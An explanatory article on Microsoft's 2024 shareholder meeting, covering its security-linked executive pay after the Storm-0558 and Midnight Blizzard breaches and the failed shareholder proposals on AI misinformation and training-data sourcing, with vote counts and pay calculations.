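# Microsoft's October 2024 proxy statement: executive pay and security, and the shareholder proposals on AI misinformation and training data

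## What did Microsoft put to its shareholders in 2024, and how did they vote?

On 24 October 2024 Microsoft issued the proxy statement for its annual shareholders' meeting of 10 December. A proxy statement, filed in the United States as Form DEF 14A, is the document a listed company sends its shareholders before a meeting, setting out top executives' pay and every item up for a vote. Microsoft reported that it had halved the cash bonus of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, over cybersecurity, and that security would count towards executives' bonuses from the next fiscal year. The ballot included six proposals from outside shareholders. Two asked for yearly reports on AI, one about misinformation and one about the data used to train AI models. The board opposed both and both lost, but the proposal on training data won more than a third of the votes.

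Anyone who owned Microsoft shares at the close of business on 30 September 2024, the record date, could cast one vote per share. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), there were 7,434,436,393 shares on that day. The meeting took place online, and shareholders could vote during it or beforehand by proxy, which means authorising someone else to cast their votes. Microsoft's proxy card named Nadella, who also chairs the board, and Sandra Peterson, the lead independent director, to cast these votes.

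### Who may file a proposal, and what a vote can do

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, obliges a company to print a shareholder's proposal and put it to a vote if the shareholder meets certain conditions. The main one is ownership. Under the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, the text of the rule, a filer must have held one of these amounts without a break:

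- $2,000 of the company's shares for three years
- $15,000 for two years
- $25,000 for one year

These sums are tiny next to Microsoft's market value, which Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2024), a voting report on the meeting, puts at about $3.32 trillion at the end of June 2024. That is roughly $447 a share, so five shares were enough for someone who had owned them for three years. The SEC explains in its guide to the rule that shareholders cannot pool their shares to reach a threshold, and that each must qualify alone even when several file together.

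A shareholder may submit one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words including the supporting argument. The shareholder must also offer times to talk with the company, and must present the proposal at the meeting or send someone to do it. A company may leave a proposal out of its proxy statement if it shows that a permitted ground applies, for example that the proposal concerns ordinary business operations or that the company has already substantially implemented it.

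Microsoft's 2024 meeting took place under a decades-old arrangement in which companies that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of their proxy statements first asked SEC staff for their view, and both sides generally followed the answer. The staff began to withdraw from that role in November 2025 and finished in August 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. A month later the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. The proposal is still being contested. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent the SEC its *Letter on Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation* (2026) on 20 November, and on 1 December McRitchie (2026) published *Lobby Day*, which offers talking points for investors who want Congress to oppose the change.

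The shareholder proposals would not have bound Microsoft even if they had passed. This comes more from state company law than from the SEC. Some states do not let shareholders give a board binding orders on certain subjects, so the SEC presumes a proposal is proper if its author words it as a recommendation or request. All six Microsoft proposals are worded as requests. The say-on-pay vote, in which shareholders approve or reject the top executives' pay, is also advisory, and its resolution includes the word "nonbinding". In director elections, by contrast, a nominee who fails to win a majority is not elected, and a sitting director who falls short can stay on for 90 days at most. An advisory vote can still embarrass a board, and companies can feel pressure to take one seriously, as Attanayake noted in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (2026).

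The board's statement in opposition appears directly after each shareholder proposal. Rule 14a-8 allows the company to argue its own view there and sets no word limit. The company must normally show the proposal's filer this statement at least 30 days before it files the final proxy statement, and a filer who finds something materially false or misleading in it can complain to SEC staff. If a shareholder signed the proxy card but left it unmarked, Nadella and Peterson voted those shares as the board recommended, which meant voting against all six proposals.

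### The nine items

Microsoft's board put forward three items: the election of 12 directors, the say-on-pay vote, and the ratification of Deloitte & Touche as auditor for fiscal year 2025. It recommended voting for all three and against all six shareholder proposals.

| No. | Shareholder proposal | Filer | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Risks of weapons development | Harrington Investments | An independent report on the risks of being known as a weapons developer |
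| 5 | Investing in Bitcoin | National Center for Public Policy Research | An assessment of whether to hold Bitcoin on the balance sheet |
| 6 | Data operations in human rights hotspots | Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo and a co-filer | A report on siting datacenters in countries such as Saudi Arabia |
| 7 | AI tools for oil and gas | As You Sow and co-filers | A report on the risks of supplying AI for new oil and gas production |
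| 8 | AI misinformation and disinformation | Arjuna Capital and co-filers | A yearly report on the risks and on Microsoft's remedies |
| 9 | AI data sourcing accountability | National Legal and Policy Center | A yearly report on the risks of improper use of data in AI training |

The six filers wanted very different things, but in its statements in opposition the board called all the requested work unnecessary, because Microsoft already considered the matter internally, had already explained its position, or already published enough about it. On Bitcoin, for instance, the board replied that the company's treasury team had evaluated cryptocurrencies before and was still following them. This argument comes close to the "substantially implemented" ground for leaving a proposal out of the proxy statement, except that here shareholders had to decide whether the existing disclosures were good enough.

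At the meeting, five of the filers' speakers appeared by recording and one, for As You Sow, by telephone. The transcript that Microsoft (2024) published shows how varied the speakers were. John Harrington argued against weapons work largely in rhyme. Michael Saylor, whose company MicroStrategy holds Bitcoin, urged Microsoft to buy Bitcoin too. Ali Al-Ahmed, a Saudi exile, asked Microsoft not to build a datacenter in Saudi Arabia.

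### The results

Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), signed the day after the meeting, contains the certified vote count. Shareholders re-elected all 12 directors, approved executive pay and the auditor, and rejected all six outside proposals. The last column below shows the recommendations of Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser (a firm that advises investors how to vote). Glass Lewis published its report on 19 November 2024, three weeks before the meeting.

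| Item | For | Against | Abstain | For, % of votes cast | Glass Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say-on-pay | 4,727,655,048 | 448,256,975 | 23,180,291 | 91.34 | For |
| Auditor | 6,042,000,471 | 364,022,603 | 11,183,406 | 94.32 | For |
| Weapons | 783,837,170 | 4,353,192,956 | 62,062,188 | 15.26 | For |
| Bitcoin | 28,234,424 | 5,148,248,368 | 22,609,522 | 0.55 | Against |
| Human rights hotspots | 1,647,287,434 | 3,495,428,268 | 56,376,612 | 32.03 | Against |
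| Oil and gas | 498,928,539 | 4,641,011,840 | 59,151,935 | 9.71 | Against |
| AI misinformation | 956,598,432 | 4,167,583,544 | 74,910,338 | 18.67 | For |
| AI data sourcing | 1,803,298,481 | 3,179,152,976 | 216,640,857 | 36.19 | For |

The percentages depend on what Microsoft divides by. It uses votes cast, meaning votes for plus votes against. For the data-sourcing proposal:

1,803,298,481 ÷ (1,803,298,481 + 3,179,152,976) = 1,803,298,481 ÷ 4,982,451,457 = 36.19%

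Abstentions drop out of this sum. If they counted, the denominator would grow by 216,640,857 to 5,199,092,314 and support would fall to about 34.7%.

The count also excludes 1,218,114,166 shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions. Brokers may vote these shares as they choose on the choice of auditor but not on any other item here, which is why so many more shares were voted on the auditor. About a billion more shares were not represented at the meeting. Support for the data-sourcing proposal was about 24.3% of all 7,434,436,393 shares.

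The misinformation proposal goes from 18.67% of votes cast to 18.4% with abstentions and 12.9% of all shares.

The all-shares figure is a poor measure of shareholder opinion because it counts shareholders who took no position as opponents. By the same measure, the pay resolution had only about 64% support, though it passed easily. The counting rule didn't change the outcome for the data-sourcing proposal either, which would have lost by more than a billion votes even if every abstainer had backed it. To pass, it needed holders of about 688 million shares to switch from against to for. Those shares make up 9.3% of the company, slightly more than the stake of its largest shareholder, Vanguard, which Glass Lewis put at 9.06%.

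The data sourcing proposal had an unusually high number of abstentions, nearly three times as many as the misinformation proposal, which had the next most, and close to ten times as many as the Bitcoin proposal. Microsoft keeps individual votes confidential, so the count doesn't show who abstained or why.

The percentages also affect whether a subject can return to the ballot. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may refuse a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one if the latest vote took place within the past three years and support fell below a threshold. That threshold is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if twice and 25% if three or more times. The proposals on data sourcing and human rights hotspots cleared all three thresholds. Those on misinformation and weapons cleared the first two, though weapons barely passed the second. The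 oil and gas proposal cleared only the first, and the Bitcoin proposal, at 0.55%, cleared none.

### How much the advice explains

Glass Lewis backed both AI proposals. It thought more information about Microsoft's exposure to misinformation could help shareholders make decisions, and it wanted them to be able to understand how the company manages AI-related risks in data sourcing. Because its advice was the same for both proposals, it cannot explain why one got almost twice the support of the other. The other votes in the table don't suggest that investors simply followed the firm either, since 32% supported the hotspots proposal, which it opposed, and 15% supported the weapons proposal, which it backed.

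Glass Lewis may also have influenced the director elections. It opposed one director, Hugh Johnston, because it thought he sat on too many boards, and he received 91.89% support, the lowest of the twelve. Most of the others received more than 98%. The National Legal and Policy Center, which filed the data-sourcing proposal, campaigned against another director, Reid Hoffman. On 8 November it filed an exempt solicitation, a public memo that urges shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their proxies, but Hoffman still received 99.20%. The third of the votes that went to the group's proposal therefore did not reflect a general willingness to follow the group.

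Glass Lewis recommended voting for the pay resolution, even though it graded the link between Microsoft's pay and performance a C. It found that Microsoft had paid more than its peers and had also performed better. The resolution received 91.34% support, about two points below the previous year's 93.3%. Because the drop was small and the vote covered the whole pay package, the result is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the change related to cybersecurity.

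### Can an outside proposal win?

Most shareholder proposals fail. *The 2026 Proxy Season*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that only about 7% of the shareholder proposals voted on at US companies in 2026 won a majority, down from 14% in 2025. Nearly all the winners concerned corporate governance. By that standard, 36% support for a report on AI training data was a respectable result, even though the proposal failed.

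But Microsoft shareholders did approve a proposal on sexual harassment in 2021. It came from Arjuna Capital, the investment firm that later filed the misinformation proposal, and the vote led to a report on the company's policies, according to coverage of the 2024 meeting by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

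## How did Microsoft tie executives' pay to security?

The pay change followed two break-ins by hackers working for foreign governments. In May and June 2023 a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which US investigators linked to China, got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the break-in first and alerted Microsoft, but when Microsoft disclosed the attack on 11 July 2023 it said, according to Glass Lewis, that it had detected and mitigated it.

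An email service checks a digital token to see whether a user has logged in, and Microsoft signs these tokens with secret keys. The Storm-0558 hackers used a stolen key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, to forge tokens. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's systems, the forged tokens also gave access to business and government mailboxes.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated major incidents but could not punish anyone, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* on 2 April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Among its findings:

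- Microsoft had stopped replacing its old consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process caused an outage, so the 2016 key still worked.
- Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
- Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and it was slow to correct a public explanation for which it had no evidence.

The Review Board wanted Microsoft to publish a plan for security reform with specific dates, and wanted Nadella to hold senior officers accountable for carrying it out.

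By then Microsoft had suffered the other break-in, by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In November 2023 the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication. From there it reached the email of some senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered this on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. In March it said the hackers had used what they stole to access some of its source code.

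### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, after the first break-in became public and before it knew of the second. It expanded the programme on 3 May 2024, a month after the Review Board's report. In a post that day titled *Security above all else*, security chief Charlie Bell promised that part of the senior leadership team's pay would depend on progress against the company's security plans and milestones, but he did not say how large a part.

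Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security on 13 June that, from the next fiscal year, one third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. The individual part is only a fraction of the bonus, and the bonus is a small fraction of pay.

### Nadella's bonus for fiscal year 2024

Microsoft's fiscal year 2024 (FY2024) ended on 30 June 2024. The proxy statement covers the pay of five Named Executives: Nadella, Smith, the finance chief Amy Hood, the commercial chief Judson Althoff, and Christopher Young, who ran business development and strategy. Each had a salary, stock awards and a cash incentive, which is an annual bonus set as a percentage of a target. Nadella's target was three times his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million, and he could receive up to double that.

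Financial results decided 70% of Nadella's bonus, with revenue and operating income counting equally. Microsoft published a target and a maximum for each. Hitting the target earned 100%, reaching the maximum earned 200%, and the published scores match a straight line between the two (in billions of dollars, after Microsoft's adjustments):

Revenue: 100% + (246.12 − 243.47) ÷ (256.86 − 243.47) = 119.79%

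Operating income: 100% + (110.87 − 103.30) ÷ (116.73 − 103.30) = 156.37%

The average is 138.08%. This scale is steep. Revenue beat its target by only about 1.1% and operating income by 7.3%.

The other 30% rested on the independent directors' assessment of Nadella in three equally weighted operational categories. They gave him 150% for product and strategy, 160% for customers and stakeholders, and 145% for culture, diversity and sustainability, an average of 151.67%. The whole bonus was therefore:

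70% × 138.08% + 30% × 151.67% = 96.66% + 45.50% = 142.16%

142.16% × $7,500,000 = $10,662,000

Security was not one of the three categories, but the directors mentioned it under product and strategy, where they credited Nadella with reaffirming security as the top priority and with handling "advancing cybersecurity challenges". In the year of the Review Board's report, security was therefore a small part of a score that was well above target.

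Nadella then asked the board to depart from the formula and pay him less, to reflect his personal accountability for security. The board agreed and paid him $5.2 million, a cut of $5,462,000, or 51%. Microsoft gave no calculation for the new figure. The board did not lower any of his scores and described his leadership as exceptional in the same passage.

Lower operational scores alone could not have reduced his payout to $5.2 million. The financial part was worth about $7.25 million, so even zeros in all three operational categories would have left him with about $2 million more than he received.

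The other four received everything the formula gave them.

| Named Executive | Operational score | Bonus, % of target | FY2024 bonus paid | FY2023 bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella | 151.67% | 142.16% before the cut | $5,200,000 | $6,414,750 |
| Hood | 153.34% | 145.71% | $3,642,750 | $2,295,250 |
| Althoff | 153.34% | 145.71% | $3,497,040 | $2,243,520 |
| Smith | 153.34% | 145.71% | $3,642,750 | $2,378,500 |
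| Young | 100.00% | 119.04% | $2,023,680 | $1,447,380 |

Their bonuses rose 40% to 59% from the year before. The compensation committee counted Smith's part in developing the Secure Future Initiative in his favour. Only one of the five bonuses was cut because of the break-ins, at the recipient's own request.

### Why his reported pay still rose 63%

Nadella's reported total pay rose from $48.5 million in FY2023 to $79.1 million in FY2024. The reported value of his stock awards grew by $32.0 million, more than the $30.6 million increase in his total pay.

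The board had kept the target value of his performance stock award at $50 million, though. The award pays out in shares after three years, and the number of shares depends on yearly business targets and on how Microsoft's shareholder return compares with those of other S&P 500 companies. A return at or above the 80th percentile multiplies the number of shares by 1.5.

Accounting rules treat a slice of an award as granted only when the company sets the targets for it, and Microsoft sets them a year at a time. The FY2024 figure therefore combines a third of each of three awards:

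| Slice | Target shares | Accounting value per share | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 of the FY2024 award | 50,850 | $385.77 | $19,616,533 |
| Year 2 of the FY2023 award | 63,742 | $418.69 | $26,688,278 |
| Year 3 of the FY2022 award | 55,209 | $451.58 | $24,931,581 |
| Total | 169,801 | | $71,236,392 |

An outside firm estimated the value per share by simulating many possible paths for the share price. Microsoft's shares had risen and had beaten the index, which made the 1.5 multiplier more likely to apply and raised the estimates. Glass Lewis valued the same equity at $55.9 million, or $329.06 for each of the 169,801 shares, bringing its figure for total pay to $63.7 million. It also calculated the pay Nadella realised during the year, counting stock when it vested. By that measure, his pay fell from $63.4 million to $51.9 million.

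The 63% increase is therefore an accounting result and a poor guide to what the board decided that year. But the cut was small by any of these measures. Without it, Nadella's reported total would have been about $84.6 million, so he gave up roughly 6.5%. His FY2022 stock award, whose three-year period ended with FY2024 on June 30, 2024, paid 157.55% of its target shares. Those shares were worth $116.6 million that day, about 21 times the cut.

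### The security category

For FY2025, the compensation committee added a Security category to the executive pay formula, based on each leader's contribution to the Secure Future Initiative. To make room, it merged the "product and strategy" and "customers and stakeholders" categories. The weight of financial results did not change.

| Part of the cash incentive | Nadella, FY2024 | Nadella, FY2025 | Others, FY2025 |
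|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| Operating income | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| Security | none | 10% | 16.67% |
| Product and strategy | 10% | merged | merged |
| Customers and stakeholders | 10% | merged | merged |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | none | 10% | 16.67% |
| Culture, diversity and sustainability | 10% | 10% | 16.66% |

At FY2024 target amounts, Nadella would earn $750,000 for Security if he scores 100%, and $1.5 million if he scores the maximum of 200%. The $750,000 is 1.25% of his $60 million target pay, which consisted of $2.5 million in salary, $7.5 million in bonus and $50 million in stock. Hood would earn about $417,000 for Security at target, or 2% of her $21 million target pay. The finance chief has proportionally more at stake than the chief executive because the individual part makes up half of Hood's bonus and only 30% of Nadella's.

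Suppose the board had used the new categories in FY2024, had given Nadella zero for security, and had scored everything else as it did:

70% × 138.08% + 20% × 151.67% + 10% × 0% = 126.99%

126.99% × $7,500,000 = about $9.52 million

Total failure on security would have reduced Nadella's bonus by about $1.14 million, leaving it 27% above target. He asked for a cut nearly five times as large. By the same calculation, Hood would have lost about $639,000 and still received $3 million.

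The performance stock award, 83% of Nadella's target pay, had no security measure in either year. In FY2025 its targets were revenue growth in Azure and other cloud services (35%), the rest of Microsoft's cloud business (35%), consumer services (15%), and Xbox content and services (15%). Xbox growth accounts for $7.5 million of a $50 million award at target, ten times as much as security. A disastrous breach could still reduce the award if customers left or the share price fell, but Microsoft's shares returned 32% in FY2024, the year of the Midnight Blizzard break-in and the Review Board's report.

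Microsoft can also reclaim pay it has already awarded, but its policy covers only restated accounts and significant legal or compliance violations, so a security failure that involves neither would not qualify.

### Is the design strong enough?

Microsoft argued that the new category would emphasise the importance of senior leaders' work on cybersecurity, and added that security now figured in pay decisions across the company. The argument is mostly about the signal this sends to employees. I think it has some force, because the Review Board had criticised Microsoft's culture and the whole workforce can see what the chief executive is graded on. The category also requires the directors to give security a numerical score every year, whereas before they could include it in a paragraph about product strategy.

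The obvious objection is the size of the stake. Another is that the committee published no security targets, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation as they can for revenue. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, examined environmental, social and governance goals in chief executives' pay at the largest US companies. It found that outsiders mostly cannot check whether executives have met such goals, and warned that boards can use them to pay more without getting better performance. Microsoft's FY2024 scores give little reason to dismiss that concern. The company published seven operational scores, three for Nadella by category and one average for each of the other four executives, and none was below 100%. Four of the five executives averaged above 150%, and Young got exactly 100%.

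Bebchuk and Tallarita also warned that narrow measures draw executives' effort away from whatever the measures leave out. A published target for fewer reported incidents, for example, would reward a company for not looking for them. But Microsoft did have usable numbers. In its September 2024 progress report on the Secure Future Initiative, it said it had removed 730,000 unused apps and 5.75 million inactive tenants (customer-style accounts on its cloud). The committee could have published a few such milestones alongside its own judgement so that shareholders could compare the two.

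The board also didn't need the category to make a large cut. It already had the power to reduce any bonus, and used that power in FY2024. The formula guarantees a small, regular consequence, but a large one still depends on the board choosing to impose it or the executive asking for it.

### Pay in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft (2025) issued its next proxy statement on 21 October 2025. Nadella's reported pay for FY2025 rose about 22% to $96.5 million, including about $84 million in stock, according to Windows Central. His bonus rose from $5.2 million to roughly $9.5 million.

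AllMind AI, a service that publishes automated summaries for investors, lists security among the measures for that year and gives a financial result of 117% and an operational result of 151.67%. This is weaker evidence than the filing itself, but the numbers fit the bonus:

70% × 117% + 30% × 151.67% = 127.4%, and 127.4% × $7.5 million = $9.56 million

If these figures are right, Nadella's operational average was the same as in the year before security became a category. The figures also imply a security score of at least 55%, because three equally weighted scores averaging 151.67% add up to 455%, and the other two could contribute at most 400%. The security score was probably a good deal higher, since 55% would require the maximum score in both other categories.

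In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft had released fixes earlier that month, but they were incomplete, so it had to issue emergency updates. It attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state-backed groups. The attacks came weeks after FY2025 ended, so by the calendar they belonged to the FY2026 assessment. But boards don't have to follow the calendar strictly. Storm-0558 broke in during FY2023, and the cut to Nadella's pay came in his FY2024 bonus.

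Microsoft filed the proxy statement covering FY2026 on 21 October 2026, according to *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026). Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the fall to weaker Xbox revenue, and Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* named gaming as the only division below target. The total can't show whether he was penalized for SharePoint, because with a $7.5 million bonus target, dropping from a perfect security score to zero would lower his pay by only $1.5 million, about a quarter of that year's fall. Shareholders are due to vote on the FY2026 package on 8 December 2026, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page.

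## What did investors ask about AI misinformation, and how did the board answer?

Microsoft's shareholders had voted on a proposal about AI misinformation a year before the 2024 meeting. The investment firm Arjuna Capital submitted that first version in 2023 on behalf of Krist Novoselic, a Microsoft shareholder and the bassist of the rock band Nirvana. It worked with Open MIC, a US nonprofit that helps investors pressure media and technology companies. Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Investors Weigh in on Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Mis- and Disinformation Problem*, a press release from the day of the vote, lists the co-filers as the campaign group Ekō, the fund manager Azzad Asset Management and two charitable foundations.

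The proposal won 21.20% support on 7 December 2023, according to *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in the database of PRI, a UN-backed investor network. The same investors took the proposal to Meta and Alphabet in spring 2024. Open MIC puts support at 53.6% of independent shareholders' votes at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. Both proposals still failed, because insiders at those companies hold shares with extra votes. Microsoft has no such shares, so they can't explain its lower figure. Investors may have worried more about Meta and Alphabet because those companies own Facebook and YouTube, where false content spreads easily.

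### Why the investors filed again

In May 2024 Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, which included a section on information integrity. Open MIC, Arjuna and Ekō refiled the proposal in July anyway. They saw the report as progress, but thought it described Microsoft's procedures at length and gave too few results. Among Open MIC's complaints:

- Microsoft explained how it looks for "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round an AI system's safeguards, but not how often they succeed.
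- It said employees had flagged more than 300 potentially harmful uses of its products in 2023, but not what the dangers were or how many of the warnings its leaders had upheld.
- It mentioned 30 responsible AI tools without explaining what they do.

Jailbreak counts would need careful handling, since a company that searches more thoroughly for jailbreaks will find more of them. The complaint about the 300 warnings is harder to answer, because readers who don't know what happened to those warnings can't tell whether the system stops anything.

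The 2023 vote may have encouraged Microsoft to publish the report, but the evidence is weak. Open MIC acknowledges that Microsoft did not present the report as a response to the proposal, and Microsoft had promised the US government to publish one every year.

Arjuna wrote to shareholders before both votes, sending its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2023) on 7 November 2023 and filing a second memo, *Form PX14A6G* (2024), on 30 October 2024, six days after the proxy statement. Support nevertheless slipped to 18.67% in the second vote. Vote counts don't record investors' reasons, but the transparency report may have satisfied some who had backed the first proposal.

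### What they asked for

Misinformation is false information, whatever the motive behind it, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately. The filers wanted a report on both within a year of the meeting, with yearly updates. It was to cover:

- the risks to Microsoft's operations and finances
- the risks to public welfare
- any steps Microsoft planned to take to remedy the harm
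- how well those steps worked

The request covered Microsoft's own role in "facilitating" false content that AI generates or spreads, not online propaganda in general.

The request was worded the same way for both votes, but the supporting evidence changed. The 2023 text, *Report on Misinformation and Disinformation*, was mostly about ChatGPT, the chatbot made by Microsoft's partner OpenAI. It also criticised Microsoft for eliminating its AI ethics and society team. The 2024 version, which Microsoft printed in its proxy statement, dropped that criticism and gave more examples from Microsoft's own products. The Washington Post had found that about 10% of Bing chat's answers were inadequate or inaccurate. Microsoft had limited its chatbot's answers to election questions in English, but Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, found partly or completely wrong answers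 in other languages. People had used Microsoft's products to make deepfake pornography (realistic fake sexual images of real people), and a political campaign had used them to build a chatbot that repeated conspiracy theories.

The language gap is the most useful of these examples because it suggests that Microsoft had a safeguard but had not applied it everywhere. The Washington Post's test was from April 2023, about 20 months before the vote, so it was weak evidence about the product shareholders were asked to judge. The deepfakes were a serious harm, but stopping them takes different work from making a chatbot's answers accurate. None of the examples included an estimate of its cost to Microsoft.

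### Could Microsoft be liable for what its AI writes?

The filers' financial argument rested largely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that generally protects online services from lawsuits over material that other people provide. If someone posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can usually sue the author but not the network.

Natasha Lamb, Arjuna's chief investment officer, argued at the meeting that AI output is different because Microsoft's own system generates it. If so, Microsoft would be the author and could lose the protection of Section 230. The filers were more cautious in the written proposal, where they wrote that many legal experts thought Section 230 "may not apply". They cited Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write the law and has said it doesn't shield companies from the consequences of their own products. They added that Microsoft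 had already faced defamation litigation over its AI.

Microsoft could reply that a chatbot often repeats what it finds on other people's websites, and that the user's question shapes the answer. Even without Section 230, someone suing for defamation would have to prove their case, and many wrong answers don't defame anyone. The size of the risk was therefore quite uncertain, which is a reasonable argument for asking the company to assess it.

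But the request let Microsoft leave out legally privileged information, which would normally include its lawyers' advice on whether it was likely to lose such a case. So even if the proposal had passed, shareholders might have learned little about the legal risk that the filers emphasised most.

### The board's reply

The board argued that the report would duplicate what Microsoft already published, and described a long list of existing work. It did not dispute the filers' examples or argue that the report would be expensive or harmful.

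In 2022, Microsoft bought Miburo, a company that studied foreign influence campaigns. Microsoft then created the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, whose analysts publish reports on foreign governments' operations, including campaigns around elections, the 2024 Olympics and the war in Ukraine.

Microsoft has four **information integrity principles**, which guide products including search, LinkedIn and Xbox. The first is to respect freedom of expression. The other three are about countering foreign influence operations: favouring trusted sources, refusing to profit knowingly from such operations, and keeping its products from amplifying them.

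Microsoft signed an accord among technology companies to combat deceptive AI in the 2024 elections. The accord's eight commitments include work on detecting deepfakes and sharing information.

Microsoft Designer, an image generator, attaches a cryptographically signed record, called Content Credentials, to each image it makes. The record identifies the AI system and when it made the image, and can show whether someone has altered the image since.

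The board pointed to the transparency report, published product documents such as one on Copilot in Bing, and the reports Microsoft files every six months under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. It said the EU reports contain detailed figures. Microsoft files similar reports in Australia.

The board also cited an outside test of Designer. The safeguards were at first 88% effective at preventing problematic images, and 96% effective after Microsoft strengthened them.

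### Did the existing reports answer the request?

They answered some parts of it much better than others.

| Part of the request | What the board cited | What its reply lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to operations and finances | Nothing specific | Any discussion of lawsuits, fines or lost business |
| Risks to public welfare | Threat Analysis Center reports, transparency report | An assessment of the harm Microsoft's own AI products had done |
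| Planned remedies | Principles, elections accord, Content Credentials, product safeguards | A response to the election errors in other languages |
| Evidence that remedies work | Designer test, EU and Australian reports | A test result for chatbot answers |

Much of the board's list is about foreign governments trying to deceive people. The Threat Analysis Center's work on that problem may be valuable, but a chatbot can give a voter wrong information without any foreign government being involved. The elections accord was also about deliberate deception, and it covered the 2024 elections, most of which were over by the time shareholders voted. Content Credentials help people trace images but don't address false statements in a chatbot's answers.

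Lamb, too, overstated her case. According to Microsoft's transcript of the meeting, she said the company's existing reports were "limited to principles". But the transparency report also covered the Designer test, in which NewsGuard, an outside company that rates the reliability of news sources, measured a failure rate, Microsoft changed the product, and the rate fell. Open MIC, Arjuna's own partner, had praised this part of the report and wanted more like it.

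Open MIC reported the same test as a fall in harmful images from 12% of test scenarios to 3.6%. These are the board's figures seen from the other side:

100% − 12% = 88%

100% − 3.6% = 96.4%

The failure rate of Designer's safeguards fell 70%, from about one in eight to about one in 28. This is good evidence that Microsoft can measure and fix such a problem. It also weakens any suggestion that the filers wanted something impossible, since Microsoft had already done it for one product.

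But it was one test of one image generator, and it didn't measure whether Copilot's written answers were accurate. A failure rate in a test also can't show how many false images reached the public or what they might cost Microsoft. The filers wanted results that outsiders could compare from year to year.

Keith Dolliver, Microsoft's corporate secretary, answered the shareholder proposals together at the meeting. He said that for many of them the company already reported "much of the information" requested. This claim was more modest than the board's argument that the report on AI misinformation was unnecessary and, judging by the proxy statement, more accurate. The board had a good answer on remedies, a partial answer on whether they worked, and almost no answer on financial and legal risk.

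### What Microsoft has published since

Microsoft has kept its promise to publish a transparency report every year. The foreword to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes it as an account of how the company builds and deploys AI and supports its customers. The third edition, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), came out on 1 September 2026, judging by the dates on the company's *responsible AI* blog page.

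Information integrity is less prominent in the 2026 edition, and no heading in the table of contents mentions it or elections. In the section on the year's trends, Microsoft treats deepfakes mainly as a tool for fraud and impersonation. It describes combining watermarks, which are embedded in the content itself, with the kind of origin record that Designer attaches to images. The combination makes sense because an origin record can get lost when someone copies an image. Microsoft hasn't dropped the subject of elections, since the blog page also lists a post from 15 September about helping voters find election information in the age of AI.

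The 2026 edition reports that Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The company reviewed more than 450 "sensitive uses" of AI in the year to June 2026, over 30% of them involving AI agents, and nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The Designer test was valuable because it showed how often Microsoft's safeguards failed, whereas these figures show only how much work the company does. Microsoft says it strengthened its safeguards against image misuse through repeated testing, but it gives no failure rates from before and after, so the filers' 2024 complaint still holds on this point.

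Microsoft has also continued to report under the EU code. The latest reports on the code's website, dated 30 March 2026, include one for Bing (disinfocode.eu, 2026). The companies write these reports themselves, so publication alone doesn't prove that they kept their commitments. For example, one commitment is to run channels through which companies' teams share information with one another. A company can confirm that such a channel exists, but outsiders would need other evidence to judge whether it works.

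### Why was the proposal missing in 2025?

The misinformation proposal was not on the ballot for the meeting of 5 December 2025, and neither Microsoft nor the filers seem to have publicly explained why. It had won enough votes in 2024 to be resubmitted under the rules on repeat proposals.

Microsoft left two other proposals off that ballot. *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) names the filers as Chris Mueller and John Chevedden. SEC staff agreed there was a basis for excluding Mueller's proposal because he had not met the share-ownership rule, and Microsoft said Chevedden's had arrived late. Neither proposal came from Arjuna or its partners, so they most likely did not file again, or filed and then withdrew.

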